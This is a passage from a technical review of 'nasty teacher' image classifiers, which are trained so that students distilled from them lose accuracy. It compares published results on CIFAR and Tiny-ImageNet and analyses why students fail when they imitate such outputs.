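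Ma and colleagues infer from the contrast between features and logits that their method "mainly modifies the weights in the final fully-connected layer". The t-SNE plots can't establish this, because they don't measure weights. Any accurate classifier has to separate the classes in its features, since the last layer can only divide them with flat boundaries. Two normal networks that start from different random weights also end up with different weights in every layer, but t-SNE plots would still show well-separated clusters for both. The nasty network appears to start from its own random weights, so its earlier layers probably have quite different weights from the reference network's.

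A more modest claim, that changing the last layer would be enough to create false peaks, is plausible. If the features of each class form a tight cluster, the last layer of a CIFAR-10 network receives roughly ten different inputs. With 512 weights for each class, it can generally turn each of those inputs into any set of ten logits, such as one with a peak at "truck" for every cat. This would involve only 5,130 of the network's 11.2 million parameters. The last layer could hardly produce very different peaks by itself for two pictures with nearly identical features.

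A direct test would be to freeze every layer of a normal network except the last and train that layer alone with the nasty objective. If the resulting network had similar peaks and did similar harm to students, the last layer would be enough, and an owner could convert an existing classifier into a nasty teacher without training a whole second network. The experiment would be fairly small, because Ma and colleagues published their training scripts and settings.

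### How far do the outputs move?

Jandial and colleagues report KL divergences between nasty and normal teachers of 0.44 on CIFAR-10 and, on CIFAR-100, 14.6 for a ResNet-18 and 10.5 for a ResNet-50. These figures are hard to interpret without the temperature, the direction and the set of images used to compute them. In the cat example, the KL divergence at τ = 4 is 0.67 with the nasty network first and 0.82 with the normal network first. At τ = 1, the same logits give 0.25 and 0.07 respectively, so the temperature alone can change the result more than tenfold.

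CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 also differ in their number of classes and in the settings used for nasty training, so the results don't show that nasty training is 33 times as effective on CIFAR-100. A comparison within CIFAR-100 is safer, assuming that Jandial and colleagues measured both networks in the same way. The nasty ResNet-18's outputs were about 40% further from its normal counterpart's than the nasty ResNet-50's were, but a ShuffleNetV2 student had similarly poor accuracy with either teacher, at 63.67% and 62.80%. The distance between nasty and normal outputs therefore seems to be a poor guide to how much the nasty outputs harm a student.

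Jandial and colleagues also trained a sequence of further networks, starting from the nasty teacher and pushing each network away from the one before it. These networks had peaks at different classes. Averaging the outputs of several of them reduced the distances from the normal teacher to 0.25, 5.8 and 5.3. The researchers argue that the important resemblances recur in every network and so survive the averaging, while the peaks peculiar to one network fade.

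This suggests that false peaks arise partly by chance in a particular training run and are not fixed by the classes. But the evidence is weak because the objective rewarded each network for differing from its predecessor. Independently training several nasty teachers against the same reference network would be a fairer test.

### Do all pictures of a class get the same false peaks?

A nasty teacher could give every picture of a cat the same false peaks, or it could give different cats different ones. The closest evidence comes from Ye, Hamidi and Yang (2025), in *Towards Undistillable Models by Minimizing Conditional Mutual Information*, who study how much a network's outputs vary within a class. For a class y, they measure

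spread(y) = average of KL(p_x, s_y) over all pictures x of class y

Here p_x is the network's output for picture x, and s_y is its average output for class y. If all cats got the same output, the spread for "cat" would be zero, even if that output was misleading. The average of this spread over all classes is the conditional mutual information in the paper's title. Ye and colleagues' proposed defence, CMIM, trains a network to keep this average low at every temperature.

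To show the spread, they picked three CIFAR-100 classes at random and plotted the outputs of three ResNet-50 networks: a nasty teacher, a CMIM network and one trained with label smoothing, which uses slightly flattened labels. For each image, they kept only the probabilities of the three classes, rescaled them to add up to one, and plotted the result as a point in a triangle. A point in a corner has all of this probability on one class. The points for the CMIM network lie in tight clusters near the corners.

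These plots are a poor way to look for false peaks. They show only three of the 100 classes, so a false peak can appear only if it falls on one of the two incorrect classes shown. Ye and colleagues also sharpened the probabilities instead of softening them, by raising each one to the fourth power and rescaling the results, which is equivalent to a temperature of 1/4. In the cat example, this would widen the gap between "cat" and "truck" from 4 logits to 16 and leave "truck" with about a ten-millionth of the probability of "cat".

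Ye and colleagues' measurements of the spread are more informative. They computed it over a range of temperatures for ResNet-50 and VGG16, another common image classifier. With a suitable temperature, the nasty teachers reached a higher spread than the CMIM networks. Their outputs therefore vary between pictures of the same class, but we can't tell from the spread alone whether the false peaks move to other classes or only change in height. These nasty teachers may also differ from the original ones. Ye and colleagues' formula for nasty training puts the normal network first in the KL divergence and leaves out the temperature, and their weight for the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 is 0.01, twice the original value.

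None of these studies measures, over a whole test set, how false peaks relate to real similarity between classes. One could measure this by averaging a normal network's softened outputs over the images in each class, which gives a table of how strongly each class resembles every other, and then making the same table for a nasty teacher. If false peaks fall at random, the two tables should show little relation outside the correct classes. If the early stage of nasty training has a lasting effect, the relation should be negative, with the highest peaks at the classes that least resemble the true one. The nasty teacher's outputs would then still contain information about the real similarities, in reverse order, and a copier who knew this might recover some of it.

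## Why does a student go wrong when it imitates these outputs?

A student that copied a nasty teacher perfectly would be exactly as accurate as the teacher. It would reproduce the false peaks but still rank the correct class first whenever the teacher did. On CIFAR-100, Ma and colleagues' nasty ResNet-18 scored 77.42%, so a MobileNetV2 student that copied it perfectly would have beaten the 69.12% that MobileNetV2 reaches when trained on labels alone, but the actual student scored 3.45%. Even a ResNet-18 student, which has the same architecture as the teacher and could in principle match it exactly, scored only 74.81%. The harm must therefore come from how real students fail to copy the teacher exactly.

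### What moves the student's logits

The student's loss adds a KL term, weighted by α τ_s², to a label term, weighted by 1 − α. The gradient of the KL divergence at logit k is (s_k − t_k)/τ_s, where s and t are the softened probabilities of student and teacher. Multiplying by α τ_s² leaves α τ_s (s_k − t_k). For the label term, the loss is the logarithm of Σ_j exp(z_j) minus the logit of the true class, and its gradient is σ_k − y_k. Here σ_k is the student's ordinary probability for class k, and y_k is one for the true class and zero for the rest. Together they give

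gradient at z_k = α τ_s (s_k − t_k) + (1 − α)(σ_k − y_k)

Training moves each logit against this gradient. In the earlier ten-class example, a normal network gave a cat picture logits of 12 for "cat", 6 for "dog" and 0 for everything else. The nasty network gave 12 for "cat", 8 each for "truck" and "frog", and −8 for everything else. Suppose a student already matches the normal network and now starts learning from the nasty one, with α = 0.9 and τ_s = 4:

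| Class | Student, τ = 4 | Nasty target, τ = 4 | Push from KL term | Push from label term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 61.7% | 56.1% | −0.20 | +0.0003 |
| dog | 13.8% | 0.4% | −0.48 | −0.0002 |
| truck | 3.1% | 20.6% | +0.63 | −0.0000006 |
| frog | 3.1% | 20.6% | +0.63 | −0.0000006 |
| each of the other six | 3.1% | 0.4% | −0.10 | −0.0000006 |

The KL term raises "truck" about a million times as strongly as the label term lowers it, again because "truck" has almost no probability at a temperature of 1.

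The label term grows as "truck" rises, and when the student's logits match the nasty network's, it pushes "truck" down by about 0.002. The KL term cancels that push once the student's softened probability for "truck" is 0.05 percentage points below the target. The loss for this picture is therefore lowest when the student copies the nasty output almost exactly, and that copy still ranks "cat" first. A wrong answer never lowers the loss here, so the gradient alone doesn't explain the lost accuracy.

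### When distillation becomes logit matching

To show that the KL term amounts to logit matching at high temperatures, Hinton and colleagues replace each exponential exp(z/τ) with 1 + z/τ, which is accurate when τ is large compared with the logits. If each network's logits also average zero for every picture, the push on logit k becomes

push on z_k ≈ (α / N)(v_k − z_k)

where v_k is the teacher's logit and N the number of classes. The student is then minimising the squared difference between its logits and the teacher's. The zero-average condition costs nothing, since a shared constant doesn't affect softmax. The condition on the temperature matters more, as the same student and teacher show:

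| Class | Push at τ = 4 | Push at τ = 20 | Logit-matching formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | −0.20 | +0.52 | +0.41 |
| dog | −0.48 | −0.90 | −0.85 |
| truck and frog, each | +0.63 | +1.22 | +1.13 |
| each of the other six | −0.10 | −0.34 | −0.31 |

The formula is roughly right at τ = 20. At τ = 4 it overstates most of the pushes and gets the direction wrong for "cat". The nasty network's suppressed classes lower its average logit, so its "cat" logit is further above average than the student's, and logit matching would raise the student's "cat" logit. But the KL term at τ = 4 lowers it, because the false peaks take probability away from "cat".

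The formula may not hold for real nasty teachers even at τ = 20. Yilmaz and Keles (2024), in *Adversarial Sparse Teacher*, measured the entropy of ResNet-18 outputs for two CIFAR-100 classes. On their scale, 100 equally likely classes give an entropy of 2. The normal network averaged 2.00 for both classes, so the temperature must have been high enough to flatten its outputs almost completely. The nasty network averaged 0.25 and 0.71, equivalent to spreading the probability evenly over about two and five classes, respectively. They don't state the temperature. If it was 20, the typical wrong class's logit must have been more than 100 below the top one, a gap far too large for the approximation. The low entropies also suggest that nasty outputs on CIFAR-100 are very sparse despite the high τ_A.

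The choice between the two regimes matters most for small students. At lower temperatures, the KL term puts little weight on matching logits far below the average. Hinton and colleagues found that a student with at least 300 units in each of its two layers did about equally well at any temperature above 8. A student with only 30 units per layer did best between 2.5 and 4. They conclude that ignoring very negative logits can help a student that is too small to learn everything. A nasty teacher produces many very negative logits, and at τ = 20 a small student has to use capacity to match them.

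### Why copies are never exact

Students also fail to match ordinary teachers. Nagarajan et al. (2023), in *On student-teacher deviations in distillation*, compared teachers and students image by image across more than 20 combinations of network and dataset. Where an image classifier was unsure, its student was often even less sure. This happened even when the two had the same architecture, and in many cases on images the student had trained on, so the student's limited capacity can't be the whole reason. Nagarajan et al. attribute part of the mismatch to gradient descent, which learns the strongest patterns in the data first. They prove that distillation exaggerates this tendency in a simplified linear setting.

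With ordinary teachers, these deviations often go along with better accuracy, so imperfect copying isn't harmful in itself. What matters is the direction of the errors. If t₀ is the ideal output, t the teacher's and s the student's, then

|t₀ − s|² = |t₀ − t|² + |t − s|² + 2 (t₀ − t)·(t − s)

The left side is the student's true error. The right side contains the teacher's error, the copying error and a term that depends on how the two align. When this last term is negative, the student's copying errors move it back towards the ideal output. Hinton and colleagues similarly observed that a small student benefits from erring towards the correct answer. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) uses a similar decomposition to study students that imitate a flawed teacher well but do the real task badly. A large squared error doesn't imply low accuracy, though, since a nasty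 teacher's output can be far from the ideal and still rank the correct class first. The student loses accuracy only if its copying errors put a wrong class first.

### The candidate explanations

Ma and colleagues hypothesize that false similarities, such as between birds and dogs, mislead the student. If so, the harm depends on which classes get the false peaks. Moving the false peak for a cat image from "truck" to "dog" should make the teacher less harmful, even if the peak stays just as high.

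Jandial and colleagues put more emphasis on competition between the false peaks and the correct class. The student has to treat the false peaks as nearly as important as the correct class, while ignoring the suppressed classes. On this account, the number and height of the peaks matter regardless of which classes they fall on.

Ma, Huang and colleagues blame the student's errors on sparsity, the lack of information about most classes. They argue in their poster that a student can't tell apart the few classes that keep their probability and will "undoubtedly" predict wrongly. This is too strong, because the soft targets still differ among those classes, and a ResNet-18 student of a nasty teacher classifies about three quarters of CIFAR-100 correctly. Research on language models supports the weaker claim that missing information makes learning harder. In *Sparse Logit Sampling*, Anshumann,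 Zaidi and colleagues (2025) prove that keeping only a teacher's top few probabilities gives the student a biased estimate of the full distribution, and they find that this hurts performance.

Thin margins could also explain the harm, though this is an inference from arithmetic, not a published finding. In the ten-class example, the closest rival to "cat" is 6 logits behind in the normal network, while the nasty network has two rivals only 4 behind. Suppose a student copies each logit with an independent, normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 2. It would misclassify the cat about 1.7% of the time when copying the normal network and about 13% of the time when copying the nasty one. The errors may also be larger with a nasty teacher, because its logits cover a wider range. If they span more than 100 on CIFAR-100, a student has to learn that whole range and still get differences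 of a few logits right. If this explanation is correct, weak students should be harmed most, and their mistakes should fall on the false peaks.

Ma and colleagues found that weak students suffer most, but they attribute this to lightweight networks relying more on the teacher's guidance. Two theoretical papers are consistent with the idea that the problem is a mismatch between teacher and student. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) shows, in a simplified regression problem, that improving a teacher eventually makes the student worse, because the teacher uses functions that the student can't represent. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026), which concerns training classifiers to resist deliberately altered images, a teacher that performs well itself fails for a similar reason. But limited student capacity can't account for all of the harm from nasty teachers. ResNeXt-29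 is larger than ResNet-18, and it still lost 3.40 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.97 on CIFAR-100 when it learned from a nasty ResNet-18.

None of these accounts easily explains a student at 3.45%. If MobileNetV2 had learned the false peaks and then picked among two to five of them at random, it would have been right 20% to 50% of the time. A score this close to the 1% expected from guessing suggests that training failed, and Ma and colleagues mention students that diverge during training. The settings seem to matter. On CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 scored 31.73% in Jandial and colleagues' experiments, with τ_s = 20 and a starting learning rate of 0.1, and 88.13% in Kundu and colleagues' experiments, with τ_s = 4 and a starting rate of 0.05. The lower learning rate can't be enough by itself, because Kundu and colleagues also used it on CIFAR-100, with τ_s = 20, and MobileNetV2 scored 7.13%.

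### Sparse outputs or misleading ones?

Yilmaz and Keles ran experiments to test their own defence, but the results also help separate the effect of sparsity from that of false similarity. They compared five kinds of ResNet-18 teacher on CIFAR-100, including the "stingy" teacher of Ma, Huang and colleagues, which gives sparse outputs. They also trained a network to produce such outputs by itself. Their defence uses the same training, but takes its targets from the normal network's outputs on adversarial examples, which are pictures altered to make that network answer wrongly. The extra peaks in the resulting teacher's outputs are therefore likely to mislead a student.

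| Teacher | Entropy, two classes | ShuffleNetV2 student | ResNet-18 student |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (labels only) | – | 72.10% | 78.28% |
| normal | 2.00 and 2.00 | 74.38% | 79.12% |
| trained to be sparse | 0.24 and 0.67 | 68.47% | 77.42% |
| nasty | 0.25 and 0.71 | 65.01% | 74.68% |
| stingy | – | 50.49% | 55.30% |
| trained on adversarial targets | 1.77 and 1.56 | 43.25% | 65.90% |

The nasty teacher and the one trained to be sparse have nearly the same entropy, but the nasty one lowers its students' accuracy by about three points more. The teacher trained on adversarial targets has much higher entropy than either and does far more harm, so low entropy can't be the only cause. False similarity fits the pattern better, since the two teachers with misleading peaks do more harm than the sparse one, whose peaks come from a normal network. The comparison isn't conclusive, because Yilmaz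 and Keles report entropy for only two classes and the teachers differ in other ways.

The stingy teacher does great damage even though its peaks aren't misleading. However, its zero probabilities are targets that no student can match with finite logits. If 20 of the 100 classes remain, the student has to push the logits of the other 80 about 120 lower to bring their combined probability down to 1% at τ = 20, and the KL term keeps widening the gap after that. The network trained to be sparse has finite logits that a student can reach, and it is much less harmful.

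On CIFAR-10, Yilmaz and Keles set the sparsity ratio to 0.1, which would leave only the top class out of ten. Such a target is just the teacher's predicted label, compared at a temperature of τ_s = 4, and contains no information about class similarity, true or false. Even so, the accuracy of a small student, ResNetC-20, fell from 92.37% to 67.98%. At this temperature, a student needs logit gaps four times as wide as at a temperature of 1 to reach the same confidence. Some of the harm in these experiments may therefore come from extreme targets that make training difficult, and have little to do with misleading information about class similarity.

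A nasty teacher's outputs also vary within a class, which may make them harder to imitate. Yilmaz and Keles picked a reference picture from each of the two classes and measured the KL divergence between its output and those of the other pictures. The average was about 0.001 for the normal network, but 0.49 and 1.07 for the nasty one. A student therefore can't learn one set of false peaks for all pictures of a class. Qian (2025), in *A Good Teacher Adapts Their Knowledge for Distillation*, links the difficulty that small students have with large teachers to this kind of variation. Ye and colleagues, however, think the variation helps a student by showing how pictures of the same class differ, so their defence reduces it. But removing it would only make distillation as ineffective as training with label smoothing, so their theory explains why a student might gain nothing but not why it falls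 far below its baseline.

### Does the harm pass to a second student?

Kundu and colleagues tested whether a student harmed by a nasty teacher also harms a model distilled from it. They distilled a ResNet-18 from a nasty ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, then used that student to teach a second ResNet-18. They repeated the process with a normal ResNet-50 as the first teacher. A ResNet-18 trained on labels alone scored 77.55%.

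| Original teacher | Its accuracy | First student | Second student |
|---|---|---|---|
| nasty ResNet-50 | 76.57% | 72.47% | 70.99% |
| normal ResNet-50 | 78.04% | 79.39% | 79.47% |

They conclude that the first student inherits the nasty teacher's "false sense of generalization" and so becomes a nasty teacher itself. Their plots for a few CIFAR-10 pictures are consistent with this, since the output probabilities of a nasty teacher's students also have several peaks. A copier therefore can't remove the damage by distilling a second time.

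The experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of inherited peaks from that of an ordinary weak teacher. The first student was already five points below the baseline, and a teacher that makes more mistakes gives worse targets. Yuan and colleagues' barely trained teacher still improved its student, which suggests that weakness alone needn't be harmful. The experiment lacks a control in which the teacher is a ResNet-18 that reached about 72.5% without any contact with a nasty teacher. Accuracy also fell less in the second step than in the first. The first student scored 4.10 points below its teacher and the second scored 1.48 points below the first, which would make sense if each imperfect copy had milder peaks than the one before.

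### Teaching only the early layers

In another experiment, Kundu and colleagues attached an extra classifier partway through the student, a ResNet-18 with four main blocks of layers. They applied the KL term, which carries the teacher's signal, to this extra classifier and trained the final classifier on labels only. With the extra classifier after the first block, the student of a nasty ResNet-50 scored 77.19%, compared with 72.47% when the KL term acted on the final classifier.

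A nasty teacher's outputs seem to do little harm to the earliest layers, or only harm that later layers can repair. This is consistent with the harm arising mainly near the output, where the student has to get the order of the peaks right. But a normal teacher's benefit also shrank, by up to 1.56 points, so both kinds of student approached the 77.55% baseline. Moving the KL term also meant the final classifier learned only from labels, so the result could show either that early layers resist the harm or that a student is safer when its final answer doesn't depend on the teacher. Kundu and colleagues could have distinguished these explanations by keeping the KL term at the final classifier and reducing its weight until a normal teacher's benefit had shrunk by the same amount.

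The "skeptical student" method builds on this idea. The student learns from the teacher through an extra classifier after the second block and also distils from its own final classifier. One such student scored 77.43% with the nasty ResNet-50 as its teacher. When it then taught an ordinary ResNet-18, that second student reached 79.22%, which is 1.67 points above the baseline. The harm therefore passed on only when the first student's final outputs imitated the nasty ones, so learning from a nasty teacher doesn't make it unavoidable.

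### Do more false peaks do more harm?

Jandial and colleagues tested their explanation by looking for teachers with more peaks. From the sequence of networks described earlier, they chose the first or second one after the nasty teacher, because these had more peaks than the original in their plots.

| Student, CIFAR-10 | Nasty teacher | Early-stopped nasty teacher | Teacher with more peaks |
|---|---|---|---|
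| Plain CNN | 82.27% | 84.62% | 80.13% |
| MobileNetV2 | 31.73% | 28.58% | 22.12% |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 79.73% | 87.81% | 73.23% |

All three students did worse with the new teacher. The same happened on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-50, where ShuffleNetV2 fell from about 63% to 54.00%. The new CIFAR-10 teacher was slightly less accurate, at 92.99% instead of 94.28%. That evidently didn't matter much, because the early-stopped teacher, included as a control, had nearly the same accuracy (93.02%) but did less harm to every student.

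However, the control gives no evidence about the number of peaks. Stopping early probably also leaves the outputs less distorted, so the gap between 87.81% and 73.23% for ShuffleNetV2 exaggerates the effect extra peaks can have. The drop from 79.73% is the fairer comparison. Jandial and colleagues illustrate the peaks in a figure but don't count them over a test set. The new networks may also have higher peaks, peaks at different classes or a wider range of logits.

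A confirmed link with the number of peaks wouldn't favour their account over the others either, because more peaks can mean more false similarities but also mean more rivals close behind the correct class. In the thin-margin calculation, going from two false peaks to four raises the student's error rate from about 13% to 21%, even if the peaks are no higher and it doesn't matter which classes they fall on.

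## How much accuracy do students lose across datasets and architectures?

Ma and colleagues tested their nasty teachers in 30 combinations of teacher, student and dataset. In all 30, the student was less accurate than the same network trained on labels alone. The loss ranged from 1.72 to 67.57 percentage points, and it depended more on the student's architecture than on anything else.

These students had good conditions for copying, including the full training set with correct labels. The distillation weight α was 0.9, and the student's temperature τ_s matched τ_A, which was 4 on CIFAR-10 and 20 on the other two datasets. A real copier wouldn't know τ_A and might choose another value, so the results are for one setting.

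### The original results

The table gives test accuracy in percent. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, the column for normal teachers covers ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and ResNeXt-29. On CIFAR-10, the only teacher was a ResNet-18.

| Dataset | Student | Labels only | Normal teacher | Nasty ResNet-18 | Nasty ResNet-50 | Nasty ResNeXt-29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Plain CNN | 86.64 | 87.75 | 82.46 | – | – |
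| CIFAR-10 | ResNetC-20 | 92.28 | 92.49 | 88.01 | – | – |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNetC-32 | 93.04 | 93.31 | 89.69 | – | – |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 95.13 | 95.39 | 93.41 | – | – |
| CIFAR-100 | ShuffleNetV2 | 71.17 | 74.00–74.50 | 64.49 | 63.16 | 58.99 |
| CIFAR-100 | MobileNetV2 | 69.12 | 72.43–73.11 | 3.45 | 3.36 | 1.55 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 77.44 | 79.03–80.84 | 74.81 | 71.94 | 68.52 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ShuffleNetV2 | 55.74 | 57.87–58.09 | 23.16 | 41.84 | 42.73 |
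| Tiny-ImageNet | MobileNetV2 | 51.72 | 54.18–55.99 | 1.82 | 1.41 | 1.09 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 58.73 | 61.45–62.38 | 44.73 | 48.24 | 54.53 |

On CIFAR-10, students lost between 1.72 and 4.27 percentage points of accuracy. These losses are large relative to the networks' low error rates. ResNetC-20's error rate rose from 7.72% to 11.99%, which is about 55% more mistakes. A normal teacher improved the same student by only 0.21 points, so someone copying a model on this dataset has little to gain from distillation and could lose much more if the teacher is nasty.

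The losses vary much more on CIFAR-100. A ResNet-18 student lost 2.63 points with a nasty ResNet-18 as its teacher and 8.92 with a nasty ResNeXt-29. ShuffleNetV2 lost 6.68 to 12.18 points. MobileNetV2's accuracy fell to between 1.55% and 3.45% with all three teachers, compared with 1% for random guessing.

Larger nasty teachers harmed the ShuffleNetV2 and ResNet-18 students more on CIFAR-100 but less on Tiny-ImageNet. On Tiny-ImageNet, ShuffleNetV2's accuracy fell to 23.16% with the nasty ResNet-18, the smallest teacher, but only to about 42% with the two larger ones. The ResNet-18 student lost 14.00 points with the smallest teacher and 4.20 with the largest. A nasty teacher's size is therefore a poor guide to how much it harms students, and so is the accuracy it gives up. ResNeXt-29 gave up the most accuracy on both datasets, but it did the most harm on CIFAR-100 and, to these two students,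 the least on Tiny-ImageNet.

It is also hard to tell how much the dataset matters. A ResNet-18 student of a nasty ResNet-18 lost 1.72 points on CIFAR-10, 2.63 on CIFAR-100 and 14.00 on Tiny-ImageNet, but Ma and colleagues used a different undermining weight ω for each dataset and a lower temperature for CIFAR-10. Kundu and colleagues used the same weight and temperature for CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, and a student in the same pairing lost 2.55 points on CIFAR-100 and 9.47 on Tiny-ImageNet. So the damage does seem to grow on the harder dataset, though two datasets can't show whether the number of classes, the image size or the difficulty of the task is responsible.

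### Students as large as the teacher, or larger

A copier might use the same architecture as the teacher rather than a smaller one. Yuan and colleagues had found that this kind of self-distillation usually helps, and it did in Ma and colleagues' experiments when the teacher was normal. A copier might also use a larger network than the teacher's, so Ma and colleagues tested that too, with ResNet-18 as the teacher.

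| Dataset | Teacher | Student | Labels only | Normal teacher | Nasty teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | 78.12 | 80.02 | 75.03 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNeXt-29 | ResNeXt-29 | 81.85 | 83.53 | 75.08 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | 62.01 | 63.91 | 51.27 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNeXt-29 | ResNeXt-29 | 62.81 | 64.22 | 59.54 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | 94.98 | 94.45 | 93.13 |
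| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | ResNeXt-29 | 95.60 | 95.92 | 92.20 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | 78.12 | 79.94 | 74.28 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | ResNeXt-29 | 81.85 | 82.14 | 78.88 |

Sharing the teacher's architecture did little to protect the student. A ResNeXt-29 distilled from a nasty ResNeXt-29 scored 75.08% on CIFAR-100, 6.77 points below its baseline. ResNet-18, which is about a third of the size, scored higher when trained on labels alone, at 77.44%.

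On CIFAR-100, a student with the teacher's architecture lost less accuracy than a smaller student of the same teacher. With a nasty ResNet-50 as the teacher, a ResNet-50 student lost 3.09 points and a ResNet-18 student lost 5.50. Kundu and colleagues also found a smaller loss for the student with the teacher's architecture (3.90 points versus 5.27), as did Yilmaz and Keles (1.56 versus 4.41). In Ma and colleagues' Tiny-ImageNet results, however, the two students lost almost the same amount.

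Students larger than their nasty teacher lost between 1.85 and 3.84 points. Nasty training explains only part of the loss for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, which also lost 0.53 points when distilled from a normal ResNet-18. This was the only one of the 30 combinations in which a normal teacher did not improve the student's accuracy. The ResNet-50 distilled from the nasty teacher was only 1.32 points less accurate than the one distilled from the normal teacher.

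A copier whose network is much better than the teacher's has less reason to distil. On CIFAR-100, distilling from a normal ResNet-18 improved ResNeXt-29 by just 0.29 points. Distilling from the nasty ResNet-18 gave ResNeXt-29 an accuracy of 78.88%, which is higher than the teacher's 77.42% but lower than ResNeXt-29 reached when trained without a teacher.

### Do light networks suffer most?

Ma and colleagues conclude that weak students such as MobileNetV2 lose much more accuracy than strong ones such as ResNet-18, because lightweight networks rely more on the teacher's guidance. The next table lists all the students of their nasty ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 by number of parameters and gives each one's change in accuracy from its baseline.

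| Student | Parameters | With normal ResNet-18 | With nasty ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShuffleNetV2 | 1.3 million | +3.07 | −6.68 |
| MobileNetV2 | 2.4 million | +3.99 | −65.67 |
| ResNet-18 | 11.2 million | +1.59 | −2.63 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.7 million | +1.82 | −3.84 |
| ResNeXt-29 | about 34.5 million | +0.29 | −2.97 |

The two lightweight networks lost more accuracy than the three large ones, but size doesn't predict the loss within either group. MobileNetV2 has nearly twice as many parameters as ShuffleNetV2 and lost almost ten times as much. The two largest students each lost slightly more than ResNet-18. They also lost more than ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where ResNet-18 lost 1.72 points, ResNet-50 lost 1.85 and ResNeXt-29 lost 3.40.

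On CIFAR-10, the ranking of the small students depends on how one measures the harm. The plain CNN, the weakest of the four, lost more than twice as many percentage points of accuracy as ResNet-18. But it already made many more errors, so its relative increase in error rate was the smallest, at about 31%, compared with 35% for ResNet-18, 48% for ResNetC-32 and 55% for ResNetC-20.

In the table above, the students that gained most from the normal ResNet-18 generally lost most to the nasty one, so reliance on the teacher explains those losses better than size does. If reliance were the cause, the same pattern should hold for other teachers, but it mostly doesn't. With ResNeXt-29 on CIFAR-100, and with all three teachers on Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 gained more than ShuffleNetV2 from the normal teacher but lost less to the nasty one. MobileNetV2's gain from a normal teacher never exceeded ShuffleNetV2's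 by more than two points, a very small difference in reliance compared with the difference of up to 59 points in their losses to the nasty one.

MobileNetV2 seems to fail in a different way from other students, not just more severely. Three groups distilled it from nasty teachers on CIFAR-100 or Tiny-ImageNet, and its accuracy was below 8% in all 13 combinations they tested. ShuffleNetV2 never scored below 23% with the same teachers and temperature. The training settings can't be the whole cause, since MobileNetV2 trained well under the same settings when the teacher was normal. A single unlucky run doesn't explain it either, because Kundu and colleagues' figures are averages over two random seeds.

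No published account explains the collapse. Ma, Huang and colleagues blame sparsity for the harm, but it would apply to ShuffleNetV2 as much as to MobileNetV2.

The published tables give only test accuracy, so they don't show why MobileNetV2 does so badly. Recording how closely it matches the nasty teacher on its training images would help explain this. A close match alongside poor test accuracy would mean that it had learned something misleading. If its training loss hardly falls, the nasty targets have made the optimisation fail, and a copier might be able to avoid the problem by changing the learning rate or the optimiser. The difference matters to the teacher's owner because MobileNetV2 accounts for all the largest losses. Without it, the largest loss in Ma and colleagues' tables is ShuffleNetV2's 32.58 points on Tiny-ImageNet, and the largest on CIFAR-100 is 12.18 points.

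### What other laboratories measured

Three other groups trained their own nasty teachers and distilled ordinary students from them. Because baselines differ between groups, the table gives the change in each student's accuracy, in percentage points, from the baseline in the same experiments.

| Dataset | Nasty teacher | Student | Ma et al. | Kundu et al. | Jandial et al. | Yilmaz and Keles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
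| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 | −2.63 | −2.55 | – | −3.60 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | ShuffleNetV2 | −6.68 | – | −7.76 | −7.09 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | MobileNetV2 | −65.67 | −62.11 | −65.75 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-18 | −5.50 | −5.27 | – | −4.41 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 | ShuffleNetV2 | −8.01 | – | −8.63 | −4.96 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 | MobileNetV2 | −65.76 | −61.52 | −65.87 | – |
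| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 | −14.00 | −9.47 | – | – |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-18 | ShuffleNetV2 | −32.58 | – | −36.52 | – |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-18 | MobileNetV2 | −49.90 | −52.20 | −54.84 | – |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-50 | ShuffleNetV2 | −13.90 | – | −36.03 | – |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-50 | MobileNetV2 | −50.31 | – | −54.79 | – |

Results on CIFAR-100 agree well across research groups. No group tested all three students, but two groups confirm that a ResNet-18 student loses a few points, two that ShuffleNetV2 loses about five to nine, and two that MobileNetV2 collapses. In Kundu and colleagues' experiments, MobileNetV2 scored 7.13% with a nasty ResNet-18 teacher and 7.72% with a nasty ResNet-50 teacher, both too low to be useful to someone copying the teacher. These scores are a little higher than the roughly 3% that Ma and colleagues and Jandial and colleagues measured,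 perhaps because Kundu and colleagues trained their students with a lower learning rate and a different schedule.

Yilmaz and Keles repeated Ma and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment with the same four students, which lost between 1.27 and 3.83 points of accuracy. The order from least to most harmed matched the original experiment. MobileNetV2, which Ma and colleagues didn't test on CIFAR-10, is the only student whose results on that dataset differ widely between laboratories.

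Results on Tiny-ImageNet vary more between papers. MobileNetV2's accuracy again collapsed in every experiment, falling to 4.81% in Kundu and colleagues' tests and to 0.85% and 1.10% in Jandial and colleagues'. But a ResNet-18 student lost 14.00 points in the original experiment and 9.47 in Kundu and colleagues' version, which gave the KL term half the weight.

The results disagree most for ShuffleNetV2. When it was distilled from a nasty ResNet-18, Jandial and colleagues' reproduction scored 23.78%, close to Ma and colleagues' 23.16%. With a nasty ResNet-50, the reproduction scored 24.27%, compared with Ma and colleagues' 41.84%. Both groups report the same temperatures and the same weight ω on this dataset, and Jandial and colleagues say they used the configurations in the released code. Something else must have differed, because even when trained on labels alone, ShuffleNetV2 scored 60.30%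 in one laboratory and 55.74% in the other.

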